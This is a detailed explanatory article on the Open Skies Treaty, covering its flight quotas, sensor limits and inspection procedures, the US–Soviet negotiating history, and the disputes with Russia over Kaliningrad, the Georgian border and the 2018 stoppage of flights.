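# The collapse of the Open Skies Treaty, the dispute over who gained more from it, and reciprocal observation of AI data centers

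## How the treaty and its observation flights worked

The Treaty on Open Skies allows its North American and European members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras and other sensors over each other's entire territory. The observed state gets a few days' notice and puts its own officials on board, and every member can obtain the pictures afterward. President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed a simpler version to the Soviet Union in 1955, without success. NATO and former Warsaw Pact states signed the treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), it had 34 members before the United States left in November 2020. Russia left in December 2021.

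The Treaty on Open Skies was meant to build confidence among its members. It does not limit weapons, unlike the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which diplomats negotiated in parallel and which capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. The preamble lists its aims as openness about military activity, help in checking compliance with other arms control agreements, and the prevention of conflict. Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) emphasize in *Open Skies*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that all members can get the same images, whereas reconnaissance satellites serve only the state that owns them. Shared images mattered most to the majority of members, which had no reconnaissance satellites of their own, while the United States and Russia stood to learn less from the flights because they did.

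NATO countries and former Warsaw Pact countries, with Russia, Belarus and Ukraine in place of the Soviet Union, had the right to sign the treaty. Nine other former Soviet republics could join at any time (Article XVII). Any other state needed the consent of all existing members, and Turkey used that rule to keep Cyprus out. The treaty took effect ten years after it was signed because Article XVII required 20 ratifications, including those of every state that had to accept eight or more flights a year. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine were among those states and did not ratify until 2000 and 2001. The signatories made nearly 400 trial flights while they waited.

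### Quotas and distances

Global Affairs Canada's *Treaty On Open Skies* (2002) describes an observation flight as one that a member conducts over another's territory with agreed sensors and on an agreed plan. A state's passive quota is the number of flights it must accept in a year, and its active quota is the number it may make. Annex A of the treaty sets the passive quotas, broadly by size of country.

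| Flights to accept each year | Members in the 1992 text |
|---|---|
| 42 | United States; Russia and Belarus together |
| 12 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Turkey, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
| 7 | Norway |
| 6 | Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg together; Denmark; Poland; Romania |
| 4 | Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Spain |
| 2 | Portugal |

Russia and Belarus formed a group under Article III and so count as one member for this purpose. A flight over either country or both uses one of the 42, and a flight by either country counts against the group's shared active quota.

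Under Article III, a state's total active quota (the flights it may make) cannot exceed its total passive quota (the flights it must accept). Any two members are entitled to the same number of flights over each other. One state may use at most half of the smaller of its own total active quota and the observed state's total passive quota, rounded up, on flights over that state. Spain must accept four flights, so no single state can make more than two over it (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Open Skies Treaty*, 2017). The US active quota and the passive quota of Russia and Belarus are both 42, so the cap on US flights over them would be 21.

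Equal entitlement still produced unequal allocations of flights. In the first distribution of active quotas, recorded in Annex A, the United States had eight flights over Russia and Belarus, while the Russia–Belarus group had four over the United States. The group spread 26 flights across eleven members (counting Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as one). The United States had only one other flight, over Ukraine, which it shared with Canada. No other member had a flight over American territory. So although the United States had a duty to accept 42 flights a year, which a phase-in rule cut to 31 at the start, other members had the right to make only four.

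Members redistribute the active quotas every year in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, the body of all members that meets in Vienna. By 1 October, a state that wants a change names the countries it wishes to overfly. If requests for one country exceed its passive quota, the interested states negotiate. If three weeks of the annual review pass without agreement about a state, the previous year's distribution for that state stands. Members can also arrange flights outside the quotas with the consent of the observed state (Annex L), and Ukraine invited flights over its territory in 2014.

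Annex A also sets a maximum flight distance for every airfield from which an observation flight may start. In the United States, the 1992 limits were 4,900 kilometers from Washington Dulles, 4,800 from Lincoln in Nebraska, 4,000 from Travis Air Force Base in California and 3,000 from Elmendorf in Alaska. In Russia, they were 5,000 kilometers from Kubinka, near Moscow, and from Ulan-Ude in Siberia, and 6,500 from Vorkuta in the Arctic and Magadan in the far east. Small countries have shorter limits. A flight from Košice, in what is now Slovakia, could cover only 400 kilometers.

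To keep remote places within reach under such limits, Annex E requires each state to choose its airfields so that every point on its mainland is within 35 percent of the maximum flight distance from at least one of them. With a 5,000-kilometer limit, that is 1,750 kilometers. An aircraft that flies straight to the farthest point and back uses 70 percent of its maximum distance, leaving the rest for detours.

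The treaty sets looser rules for territory separated from the mainland. A state may apply the same 35 percent rule there. If the territory is less than 600 kilometers away and the rule does not already cover it, the state may instead set a separate maximum flight distance in Annex A. If it is more than 600 kilometers away, the state must provide special procedures, possibly with refueling stops. In 1992, Annex A had separate distances for Denmark's Faroe Islands and Spain's Canaries, but none for Hawaii or for Kaliningrad, the Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. Annex E did list Honolulu as a refueling airfield. Hawaii and Kaliningrad each later acquired a sublimit, a cap on flight distance over one region that is tighter than the cap for the whole country.

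### Sensors and certification

Article IV permits four types of sensor and limits the ground resolution of each, which is the smallest distance between two objects on the ground at which an image shows them as separate.

| Sensor | Finest resolution allowed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Optical cameras (panoramic and framing) | 30 centimeters | Vehicles and their general type, bases, roads, factories |
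| Video cameras | 30 centimeters | Similar detail, with a live display on board |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimeters | Heat, by day or night, which can reveal whether a vehicle or plant is in use |
| Synthetic aperture radar | 3 meters | Buildings, airports and ships, through cloud and in darkness |

At a resolution of 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a truck from a tank. The Congressional Research Service judges that the sensors yield basic information on forces and activities but no detailed technical intelligence, such as how electronic equipment works. The radar builds its image from echoes gathered along the flight path, and that image is too coarse to pick out individual vehicles reliably. Before 2006, a flight could use the infrared scanner only if both states agreed. In practice, the flights relied mainly on the cameras.

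Article IV sets two other limits on the equipment a member can bring. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members, which rules out secret technology. The aircraft also may not carry equipment that collects or records electronic signals, except what it and its sensors need to operate.

Video cameras have their own entry in the list because of a compromise. Western negotiators wanted a broad category of "electro-optical" sensors, which includes digital cameras, but Russia objected. Dunay and colleagues report that the West accepted video because it left a way to add other electro-optical sensors later. Optical cameras originally recorded on black-and-white film (Article IX). Members could switch to other recording media or better sensors through the commission, without amending the treaty, as long as the resolution limits still applied.

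Before any aircraft type makes observation flights, it and its sensors must pass certification, an inspection by other members (Annex D). The owner gives 60 days' notice, and up to 40 inspectors may come, no more than four from one country. They spend up to three eight-hour periods examining the aircraft on the ground. Then the owner flies it over a calibration target, a set of black and white bars of different widths, and the inspectors study the images to find the lowest height at which each camera stays within its limit. A camera that resolves 30 centimeters from a given height would see more from lower down, so the resolution limit becomes a minimum altitude in flight. (How to read a resolution figure off those bars was itself a matter of dispute.)

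If the states that took part in certifying an aircraft cannot agree on the certification report, the aircraft may not make observation flights until they do. Members that did not take part have no right to reject the report's conclusions. A single participating state can therefore, in effect, block a rival's new aircraft from observation flights. The United States withheld its approval of new Russian cameras for part of 2018.

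### One flight, from notice to photographs

The observing state notifies the observed state and all other members at the same time, at least 72 hours before its team arrives (Article VI). The notice gives the point of entry, the aircraft, the names of the personnel and the approximate length of the flight, but no route. The observed state must acknowledge it within 24 hours. Members agreed to try to keep the 72 hours off weekends so that governments would not need to be ready for visitors at all times, according to an article-by-article analysis on the Federation of American Scientists' site. The Congressional Research Service points out that three days is long enough for the host to suspend a sensitive exercise. The flights are therefore better suited to observing fixed installations, such as bases, depots and railways, than to finding something the host wants to hide for a few hours.

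The observing state may bring its own aircraft or use one that belongs to another member, unless the observed state chooses to supply the aircraft, which specialists call the taxi option. This spares the observed state from having a foreign military aircraft over its territory, but its own aircraft must carry all four types of sensor at the best performance the treaty allows, apart from some leeway on the radar, and the observing state's team may direct or operate the sensors (Article IV and Annex G).

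When a foreign observation aircraft lands, both sides check that the covers over its sensor openings are in place. Only someone outside the aircraft can remove them, so the crew cannot take pictures on the way in. The host may then send up to ten inspectors aboard for as long as eight hours to confirm that everything matches the certified model and nothing else is on the aircraft (Annex F). The inspectors may use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment, and if they still doubt a sensor, they can ask for a demonstration flight of up to two hours over a calibration target.

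The observing team does not submit its mission plan, which gives the exact route, altitudes and timing, until it reaches the airfield where the flight will start. The flight may begin no sooner than 24 hours later. The host therefore knows at least three days ahead that a team is coming, but may learn where it will look only one day ahead. The host has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes. If the two sides have not agreed within eight hours, the observing state may cancel the flight, which then does not count against its quota.

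The flight plan can cover any point in the country, including airspace that the host closes to ordinary traffic. The aircraft must fly straight legs between declared points without circling over one spot, and must stay at least ten kilometers from the border with any neighboring state outside the treaty. The border rule became contentious along Russia's frontier with South Ossetia and Abkhazia, two breakaway regions of Georgia, because the treaty's members disagreed about whether these were states.

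Officials of the observed state, called flight monitors, are on board during the flight. There are normally two, plus an interpreter and one more monitor for each sensor control station. They may move freely about the aircraft, including the flight deck, watch the sensors at work and listen to the radio, and the chief monitor may speak with air traffic control. Observation flights take priority over regular air traffic, and the host must ensure that its controllers assist them. The observing team must complete the flight within 96 hours of arriving unless the two states agree otherwise.

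The treaty bans transmitting images from the aircraft during a flight, which Dunay and colleagues explain as a safeguard against using the flight to guide an attack. After landing, the two states seal the film in each other's presence, and officials from one may watch the other develop it. If there is only one negative, the observing state has the right to the original and the observed state to a complete first-generation copy, so the observed state knows what was photographed.

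Every other member may then request copies of the images from the observing state at its own expense (Article IX, Section IV). Within seven days of leaving the observed country, the observing state must send all members a report listing the route, times and sensors used, so they know what to request. A member with no aircraft and few flights of its own can therefore collect images of another country for as long as others keep flying over it. Article IX limits use of the data to the purposes of the treaty, but it has no express rule about members passing copies to a state that has left. Russia and the remaining members disagreed over this after the United States withdrew.

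### What a state may refuse, and on what grounds

During the negotiations the Soviet Union proposed letting states exclude areas from observation on grounds of "national security". It also wanted temporary closures around training grounds and space launch areas, and later a minimum altitude of 10,000 meters over nuclear plants, chemical plants and densely populated areas. Dunay and colleagues report that even Moscow's allies did not support excluding areas. As a compromise, the negotiators adopted the category of hazardous airspace from the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets standards for air traffic. A state may mark such zones for flight safety, public safety or environmental protection, but not to protect secrets.

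The observed state cannot refuse a flight simply because its mission plan crosses hazardous airspace. It must specify the hazard, then either accommodate the flight, by suspending the dangerous activity or fitting the flight around it, or propose another altitude, route or time (Article VI, Section II). None of its changes may "preclude observation of any point on the entire territory". The Congressional Research Service describes this as a power to restrict flights for safety reasons, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation uses similar terms, but the power in the treaty text is narrower. Bad weather, a closed airfield or a live firing range can alter a flight, but none of them puts a place permanently out of view. To protect its secrets, a government has to rely on the notice period, the resolution limits and the inspection of the aircraft.

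Article VIII allows a state to prohibit a flight outright in two cases: the flight does not comply with the treaty, or the visitors arrive more than 24 hours late. Under Annex F, a failed inspection also leads to a prohibition. The refusing state must record its reasons in the mission plan at once and send every member a written explanation within seven days. A prohibited flight does not count against either side's quota.

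Under the treaty, the observed state is the first to judge whether a mission plan complies with the rules on distances and borders. This is a weakness because a government can interpret a rule in its own favor and cite the treaty to refuse a flight. The observing state can protest, propose alternatives or go home, but nobody at the airfield has the authority to settle who is right.

### How members decide, amend and leave

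Such disagreements go to the Open Skies Consultative Commission. Under Article X, any member may put any issue about the treaty on the commission's agenda, and its tasks include considering questions of compliance and differences of interpretation. The treaty calls for at least four regular sessions a year, and The Moscow Times (2020) described monthly meetings at the headquarters of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The commission's proceedings are confidential unless the members agree to publish them.

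The commission acts by consensus, which Article X defines as the absence of any objection from any member. A state whose conduct is in question can therefore block any ruling against it, and there is no arbitrator or schedule of penalties. The rule did little harm in routine business, since members had a common interest in getting flights done. In a serious dispute, the complaining state could only apply diplomatic pressure, impose restrictions of its own, or leave the treaty.

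The commission can change the distribution of active quotas, the categories and capabilities of sensors, the sharing of data and costs, and minor technical matters by consensus. Anything larger needs an amendment under Article XVI. A member submits the text to Canada or Hungary, and if at least three members ask within 90 days, all members hold a conference to consider it. Every member must approve the amendment and then ratify it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. A review conference meets three years after the treaty takes effect and every five years after that.

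Leaving is much easier. Under Article XV, a state must give six months' notice to one of the depositaries and to all other members, but it need not give a reason. The depositaries must then convene a conference of members 30 to 60 days after receiving the notice to consider how the departure affects the treaty. The conference cannot delay the departure.

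## Who was expected to gain, 1955 to 1992

The treaty entitled any two members to the same number of flights over each other, but few of the people involved expected both to learn the same amount. The United States had far more to learn than the Soviet Union when Eisenhower proposed mutual flights in 1955, and President George H. W. Bush thought it still did when he revived the idea in 1989. By 1993, when the Senate examined the finished treaty, American officials had largely stopped expecting the United States to learn more.

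### Eisenhower's offer and Khrushchev's refusal

On 21 July 1955, at a summit in Geneva with the Soviet Union, Britain and France, Eisenhower proposed that the two superpowers exchange blueprints of their military installations and photograph each other's territory from the air. He had raised inspection the day before with Marshal Georgy Zhukov, the Soviet defense minister and a wartime colleague. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of the Conversation at the President’s Luncheon, President’s Villa, Geneva* (1955), Eisenhower conceded that no inspector could find 500 hidden atomic bombs, but argued that airfields, long-range bombers and missile factories were too large to hide. Zhukov agreed in principle that such inspection was possible, though he thought that reducing forces mattered more.

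A week after Geneva, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles explained the American reasoning to the National Security Council. He said that no state would start a nuclear war unless it was sure of escaping retaliation, and that the flights would remove that assurance by making surprise impossible. Some Americans saw more danger than benefit. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Dulles's answer to Senator William Knowland, who imagined hundreds of Soviet planes dropping nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few planes.

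Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, rejected Eisenhower's proposal at the buffet on the day Eisenhower announced it. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador to Moscow, took the notes and described the Soviet reaction as "100 percent negative" (Bohlen, 1955, *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*). Khrushchev said the flights would only let both countries' intelligence services confirm the fragments they already had, while armaments stayed the same or even grew. Eisenhower told Zhukov that Zhukov would surely have paid a great many rubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Both Soviet leaders agreed that this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure. The disagreement was hard to resolve because the same photograph of an airfield could help a country fight a war or reassure it in peacetime.

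In Bohlen's record, Khrushchev did not complain that the Americans would learn more. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, made that argument more clearly in a public reply two weeks later. He said both countries were so large that each could hide whatever it liked, and that the plan left out forces stationed in other states. The second point mattered because the United States was building bases abroad, which flights over American territory would not show. Washington offered in October 1955 to extend the flights to its overseas bases, according to a chronology in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, but Moscow still refused, so the bases were not the main obstacle. In December the UN General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both Eisenhower's flights and a Soviet plan for ground inspectors. Bulganin declined the flights again in February 1956, according to the ICAAD chronology.

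Dunay and colleagues conclude that the flights were bound to benefit the United States more, because the Soviet Union was a closed society. They quote the verification specialist Allan Krass, who argued that in 1955 the United States already had the weapons for a nuclear strike on Soviet forces and lacked only accurate data on targets. They doubt that any American politician planned such a strike, but Soviet generals could not be sure. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks Eisenhower genuinely feared a surprise attack, but also sees the offer as part of a campaign to discredit Soviet peace overtures. A Soviet refusal would have done Eisenhower little harm, because he had already approved the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane that began flying over the Soviet Union without permission in July 1956.

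After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, CIA director Allen Dulles defended the overflights in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee*. He complained that Soviet "spy trawlers" could watch the American coast from a few miles offshore while Moscow treated a plane 15 miles up as aggression. From the 1960s, satellites eased this problem by letting each superpower photograph the other from orbit without its consent.

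### Bush and the argument from openness

Bush proposed the flights again on 12 May 1989, in a speech at Texas A&M University. He later wrote that the United States was "so open already" that the Soviets would learn little more about it, and that the Americans "had much to learn about the Soviet Union" (quoted in Jonathan Masters, *Open Skies: Another Dying Arms Control Agreement?*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2020).

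The argument is that identical rules favor the open society. When two states accept the same number of flights with the same cameras, each gains only what the pictures show that it didn't already know. Soviet officials had already learned a great deal about the United States from newspapers, published budgets and free travel, so a flight there would add little. Much of the Soviet Union was closed to foreigners, so a flight there would add more.

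This argument counts only one source of prior knowledge. By 1989, American satellites had photographed the Soviet Union for almost three decades, so aircraft could add less about the bases already covered. The United States was also less open from the air than Bush's remark suggests. Foreign inspectors had seen only a few American sites, under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies worried about sensitive programs. They estimated that they could tolerate one Warsaw Pact flight a week, given enough notice. Dunay and colleagues report that Soviet strategists considered it very important to fly over the United States, which no other agreement allowed.

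Bush also meant the offer as a test of Mikhail Gorbachev, whose policy of glasnost promised openness. Refusing would embarrass Gorbachev, and accepting would give the United States the flights it wanted. Khrushchev had suspected a similar motive in 1955, when he told Eisenhower that some people made proposals knowing the other side would reject them.

### Why Moscow accepted

At the 1984–1986 Stockholm talks on military confidence-building, Soviet diplomats at first called aerial inspection "a legalized means of collecting intelligence data". Twenty days before the talks ended, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, announced that Moscow would accept inspection from the air and on the ground. After that, Soviet negotiators argued mostly about the conditions of the flights. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate on Open Skies in September 1989 but took two more years to accept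 the core of the plan.

Peter Jones, who wrote a history of the negotiations, recalls in Page 99 Test's *Peter Jones's Open Skies* (2014) that the first two rounds, in Ottawa in February 1990 and Budapest that spring, failed because of obstinate bureaucracies on both sides. Bush had to make the American intelligence agencies drop an attempt to gain a one-sided advantage. The Soviet military resisted until the hard-liners' failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, after which opponents of the flights lost their posts and the talks resumed in Vienna.

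Western concessions and a separate dispute over heavy weapons also helped bring about an agreement. In 1990, Moscow moved about 57,000 heavy weapons east of the Urals, where inspectors under the treaty on conventional forces could not go. NATO governments wanted flights over Siberia so they could see these weapons. In return, the Soviet side gained flights over the whole of the United States and Canada. Moscow accepted the bargain in 1991, and Russia signed it in 1992. Unlike Eisenhower's proposal, it allowed for limits on the cameras and gave every member the images. By then, satellites had already exposed much of what the Soviet Union had hidden in 1955.

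### Which territory, and whose aircraft

NATO proposed from the start that the whole territory of every member should be open. The Soviet delegation tried and failed to exclude areas on security grounds. It also asked for flights over members' bases in other countries, such as American bases in the Philippines, a request similar to Bulganin's complaint of 1955. The United States refused, partly because the host countries had not joined the talks, and Moscow dropped the request late in the negotiations.

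Dunay and colleagues trace the settlement to a 1990 meeting in Irkutsk between Secretary of State James Baker and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Under its terms, the Soviet Union would open all its territory, and an observed state could insist on supplying the aircraft (the taxi option). The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) dates the Soviet concession on territory to the Vienna session of November 1991, after the failed coup. Both dates could be right if the ministers agreed on a formula that the Soviet military blocked for another year.

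In its analysis for the Senate, the State Department stated four times that no member could close an area for national security purposes. Russia later shortened or refused flights under the rules on distance, safety and borders, without claiming such a right, and this led to new disputes among the members.

The dispute over aircraft began with a Soviet fear that foreign planes would carry hidden equipment. At Stockholm, Soviet diplomats had warned that a foreign plane could spy on "any installation that is not the object of monitoring". NATO wanted the observing state to fly its own plane because that state would trust its own sensors. The treaty addressed the Soviet fear with the taxi option, which let the host supply the aircraft, and the Western concern by requiring the host's aircraft to carry a full set of sensors.

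The An-30 that Russia planned to use at first could not take adequate pictures from high altitude, so it would photograph only narrow strips. The Senate committee still saw a disadvantage for the United States. American officials told the committee that they did not intend to make visitors use an American plane, though doing so could have removed the risk of secret signals collection. The committee noted that if the United States demanded these "taxi flights" and Russia did the same, American flights over Russia would be less useful. The United States therefore accepted Russian planes with Russian cameras over its own territory and relied on certification and inspection to control them. The American complaint in the 2010s was about those cameras.

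### How good the sensors, and who gets the images

In December 1989, NATO proposed to allow every kind of imaging sensor. Its list at Budapest included air samplers, magnetometers and instruments for measuring gravity. Moscow wanted only cameras, but later accepted radar with a resolution of 10 meters. *The Treaty on Open Skies* (Clear and Block 1999), an official history for the US Defense Department, reports that NATO demanded cameras with a resolution of 15 centimeters at Budapest and the Soviet side would allow no better than 30. The Senate committee describes 30 centimeters as the Western objective, since it let an analyst tell a tank from a truck but not one model of tank from another. The 15-centimeter demand suggests that the West had first hoped for more detail.

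The Soviet military knew that American satellites took sharper pictures than the treaty flights would. According to the committee, it did not want the pictures from those flights to reach all the other members. The Soviet delegation argued that NATO's proposed limit of 30 centimeters for infrared sensors would help an attacker plan. It accepted a limit of 50 centimeters and a three-year delay.

The United States also limited its own gain. Eastern European governments, which no longer wanted to depend on Moscow for equipment, won a promise that all members would have access to equally capable sensors, but Washington would not export its best ones. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that the West was ready to shorten the list of sensors but not to sell them to the Soviet Union. Equal access and export controls together limited the sensors the Americans could fly, and the 3-meter limit for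 radar came mainly from American worries about technology transfer.

Soviet and later Russian negotiators resisted digital sensors because their own industry was behind, so the treaty started with film. Two decades later, Russia asked the commission in Vienna, where every member had a veto, to approve digital cameras, and American officials objected.

The sides also disagreed about who should receive the pictures, and Moscow wanted more openness than Washington did. The Soviet delegation asked for "equality in acquiring and in access to information". NATO wanted each alliance to share pictures only among its own members. The chief American negotiator, John Hawes, explained that Warsaw Pact states could use Western pictures of their own territory to see how visible their forces were, and then improve their camouflage.

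Two developments undercut that position. Once the negotiators had fixed exact limits for each sensor, any state could calculate how visible it was without seeing the pictures. The Warsaw Pact then dissolved, so its former members had no alliance to share images with, and they wanted pictures of Russia. The treaty gave every member the right to buy copies of the images. The Senate committee warned that images might pass beyond the members, perhaps to terrorists, and suggested exempting the images from American freedom-of-information law. After 2020, Russia likewise feared that its neighbors would pass pictures of Russian territory to the United States.

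### States without satellites

Canada pressed Bush to include the allies in what he had first conceived as a bilateral offer. Its foreign minister, Joe Clark, pointed out that the superpowers photographed smaller countries by satellite, and that those countries could neither stop it nor do the same. The flights offered them an independent way to check on military activity. Clark also thought that satellites were inadequate for future verification needs. Clouds could block their view and their orbits were predictable, whereas an aircraft could fly below the clouds.

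Most members mainly wanted to observe the Soviet Union. Only states with their own satellites could see the 57,000 weapons beyond the Urals. The Senate committee noted that the best images previously available to other members were commercial ones from the French SPOT satellites. France wanted the treaty to treat states individually because it expected Moscow's allies to be more interested in flying over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. By the Budapest round, this was clearly the case. Hungary and Romania signed their own agreement on mutual flights in May 1991 without waiting for the others.

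The first distribution of flights shows the same interest, with 28 over Russia and Belarus and four over the United States. The numbers reflect more than how open each country was. NATO members had apparently agreed informally not to fly over one another, so only Russia and Belarus asked to fly over the United States.

By then, Hawes expected the largest gains to go to states without satellites. The Senate committee found that the treaty would bring the United States no significant information unless its members approved better sensors. The committee wrote that Washington might once have sought such gains but had not obtained them. It recommended that the United States not use its full quota of flights after the first year or two unless the flights clearly promised useful information. Hawes and other witnesses argued that the treaty would contribute to international stability, and the committee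 left others to judge that argument. The committee expected the flights to expose little or no sensitive defense information beyond what the government was willing to disclose.

Russian officials made a more favorable estimate of their own country's gains. Dunay and colleagues quote an analytical note prepared for the Duma, the lower house of the Russian parliament, which ratified the treaty in 2001. According to the note, the flights would add 6 to 7 percent to the volume of information available to Russia and partly compensate for Western superiority in gathering it, at little expense. The volume of information is a poor measure of its value, and the note supported a treaty that the Russian military had long opposed. But it described the treaty as "advantageous to Russia" almost two decades before American officials made a similar claim as a reason to leave.

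## Russian limits on flights and the American replies

The State Department first raised concerns about Russia's conduct under the treaty in its compliance report for 2004. Most of its later complaints were about limits on flights over particular areas. Russia had its own complaints about the United States. The members settled several of these disputes in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, but four were still open when the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020. They concerned Kaliningrad, the border with Georgia, Crimea and a military exercise near the city of Orenburg.

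### Restrictions that the two sides dropped

*The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef, 2020) lists several disputes that ended in agreement. In April 2016, Russia lifted its altitude restrictions over Chechnya. That year, the United States also opened all its island territories to Russian flights, as Moscow had repeatedly requested. In June 2017, Russia said it would stop restricting airspace when senior officials were traveling.

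The restrictions Russia imposed when its officials were traveling had a weak legal basis. Russia forced an American flight off its agreed route in 2014, and something similar happened to a British flight in June 2015, according to the State Department's 2016 findings, which the blog Vessel of Interest (2016) reprinted. Russia cited force majeure, an event beyond a government's control. According to Code and Dagger's *How the US Says Russia Is Cheating in the 'Open Skies'*, the State Department objected that a government can foresee and control its own officials' movements.

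The members handled a dispute over central Moscow differently. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Washington Pulls out of Open Skies Treaty, Distressing Allies but Pleasing Moscow* (2020) contrasts a low Russian flight over downtown Washington in August 2017 with Russia's refusal to allow a similar flight over the Kremlin. Graef notes that many members restrict altitude over their capitals, so the commission discussed the issue as part of wider talks on air traffic control.

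### The 500-kilometer sublimit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad, Russia's detached region on the Baltic Sea, is small and heavily militarized. Observation flights could reach it from Kubinka, near Moscow, where the maximum flight distance had risen to 5,500 kilometers. In April 2014, a Polish flight went back and forth across the region. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, this caused problems in the region's limited airspace, disrupted its only international airport and imposed serious costs. That June, Russia announced that observation flights could cover at most 500 kilometers over Kaliningrad.

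Graef finds that Kaliningrad meets none of the treaty's conditions for a separate limit on detached territory. It is less than 600 kilometers from the rest of Russia and roughly 1,000 kilometers from Kubinka, well within the 1,925 kilometers that the 35 percent rule allows. A commission decision of March 2004 also bars a state from reducing the maximum distance at an existing airfield or increasing the number of flights needed to observe its whole territory. Russia could have set a separate limit for flights starting at Khrabrovo, an airfield in Kaliningrad that it added to the system in 2014, but the disputed limit applied to flights from Kubinka.

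Russia replied that the limit at Kubinka was still 5,500 kilometers and that observers did not need any more flights to cover Russia. It also said 500 kilometers was enough to photograph 77 to 98 percent of Kaliningrad. Graef thinks Russia was stretching the treaty's wording as far as it would go. Even on Russia's figures, one flight would miss 2 to 23 percent of the region, so seeing all of it would take a second flight and use more of the observer's quota. Russia's argument works only if the observer can photograph the rest on another flight over Russia that it would have made anyway.

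The safety argument is somewhat persuasive as an objection to one unusually long flight, but less so as a reason for a permanent limit. Observation flights already had priority over regular air traffic, and Russia could have objected to another zigzag route when it reviewed the mission plan. The sublimit applied to every observer, whatever its route.

Under the sublimit, a team could still choose to observe any base in Kaliningrad, but it might not be able to see all of them on one flight. The Heritage Foundation (2020), an American think tank, acknowledged that the sublimit did not close any particular place, though it listed the sublimit among Russia's violations. The United States said that full coverage needed about twice the permitted distance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*.

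In 2017, Russia rejected three American flight plans that exceeded the sublimit, and the observers shortened them under protest. According to the U.S. State Department's 2020 compliance report, observers tested the sublimit again on three shared missions in 2019: one by Slovakia and Poland, one by Germany and Latvia, and one by the United States and Italy. Russia enforced it each time.

In February 2020, Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometers over the region, five more than its limit. James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, called the flight "very cooperative". Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said in May that it was only "a very slightly longer flight" and that Russia treated its obligations as optional (Reif and Bugos (2020), in *Critics Question U.S. Open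 Skies Complaints*). The observers gained little from a flight 1 percent longer, but it showed that Russia could make an exception to a limit it had defended as a legal and safety requirement.

In *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Graef and Davis leave open whether Russia wanted to influence the American debate about withdrawal or was preparing to compromise. American observers had little chance to find out, because the members suspended flights in March due to the coronavirus pandemic and the United States left in November.

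### The strip along the Georgian border

The treaty bars observation flights within ten kilometers of a border with a non-member state. From May 2010, Russia applied this rule to its borders with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which it had recognized as independent after its war with Georgia in August 2008. All the other members considered the two regions part of Georgia, a treaty member, so in their view the rule did not apply.

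Observers probably lost few images because of the rule. Graef points out that the panoramic cameras on American aircraft photograph a strip more than 20 kilometers wide, so in good weather and from a high enough altitude, an aircraft ten kilometers from the border would capture the ground up to it. The Russian Foreign Ministry made the same point in its own defense. But observers who accepted the rule would have been treating the two regions as independent states, and Russia would have cast doubt on its own recognition of them by dropping it. The commission could not decide this question because Russia could block any ruling.

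Georgia and Russia continued to fly over each other for some time after the war, each time with Britain as a partner. In April 2012, Georgia announced that it would stop carrying out the treaty with Russia. It refused Russian flights and gave up its own flights over Russia. Davis explains this as a defense of Georgia's territorial integrity. But the refusal was hard to reconcile with the treaty, which gives grounds for prohibiting particular flights, not every flight by one member. Russia accused Georgia of violating the treaty.

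On 23 April 2018, Russia offered to allow flights in the strip again, without giving up its interpretation of the rule. It said it would make the permission permanent if Georgia accepted Russian flights. According to the U.S. State Department's 2019 compliance report, the United States replied that Russia should open the strip without conditions. A joint American, Swedish and German team tested the offer on a mission between 8 and 12 April 2019. Russia rejected the team's plan to fly within ten kilometers of the border, and the team changed the route under protest. Georgia had not resumed accepting Russian flights, so the refusal was consistent with Russia's condition.

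### How Georgia's refusal stopped flights in 2018

Russia kept asking for flights over Georgia in the annual quota negotiations. In October 2017, it successfully bid for one, according to Graef, and Georgia then withheld its consent to the whole distribution for 2018. The State Department held that without an approved distribution, members had no obligation to receive flights. The treaty provides for the previous year's distribution to carry over, and the department did not explain why it had not. No regular quota flights took place in 2018, although a group of members made one voluntary flight over Ukraine in December.

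The evidence for the Georgian explanation is stronger than for the Congressional Research Service's account, which is that the United States delayed the year's flights by blocking approval of Russia's new cameras. The State Department, the Pentagon, Graef and the German research center BITS (2018) all blame the quota dispute, and BITS specifies that Georgia refused any distribution that included a Russian flight over its territory. The camera dispute also could not have stopped a German flight over Russia or a Russian flight with an older, already certified aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats the American refusal to certify the new Russian Tu-214 as a separate problem.

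The stoppage mainly hurt members that were not involved in the dispute. Senator Bob Corker, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in September 2018 that the United States could live without the data but that the 32 other countries did not have the same alternatives (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (2018)).

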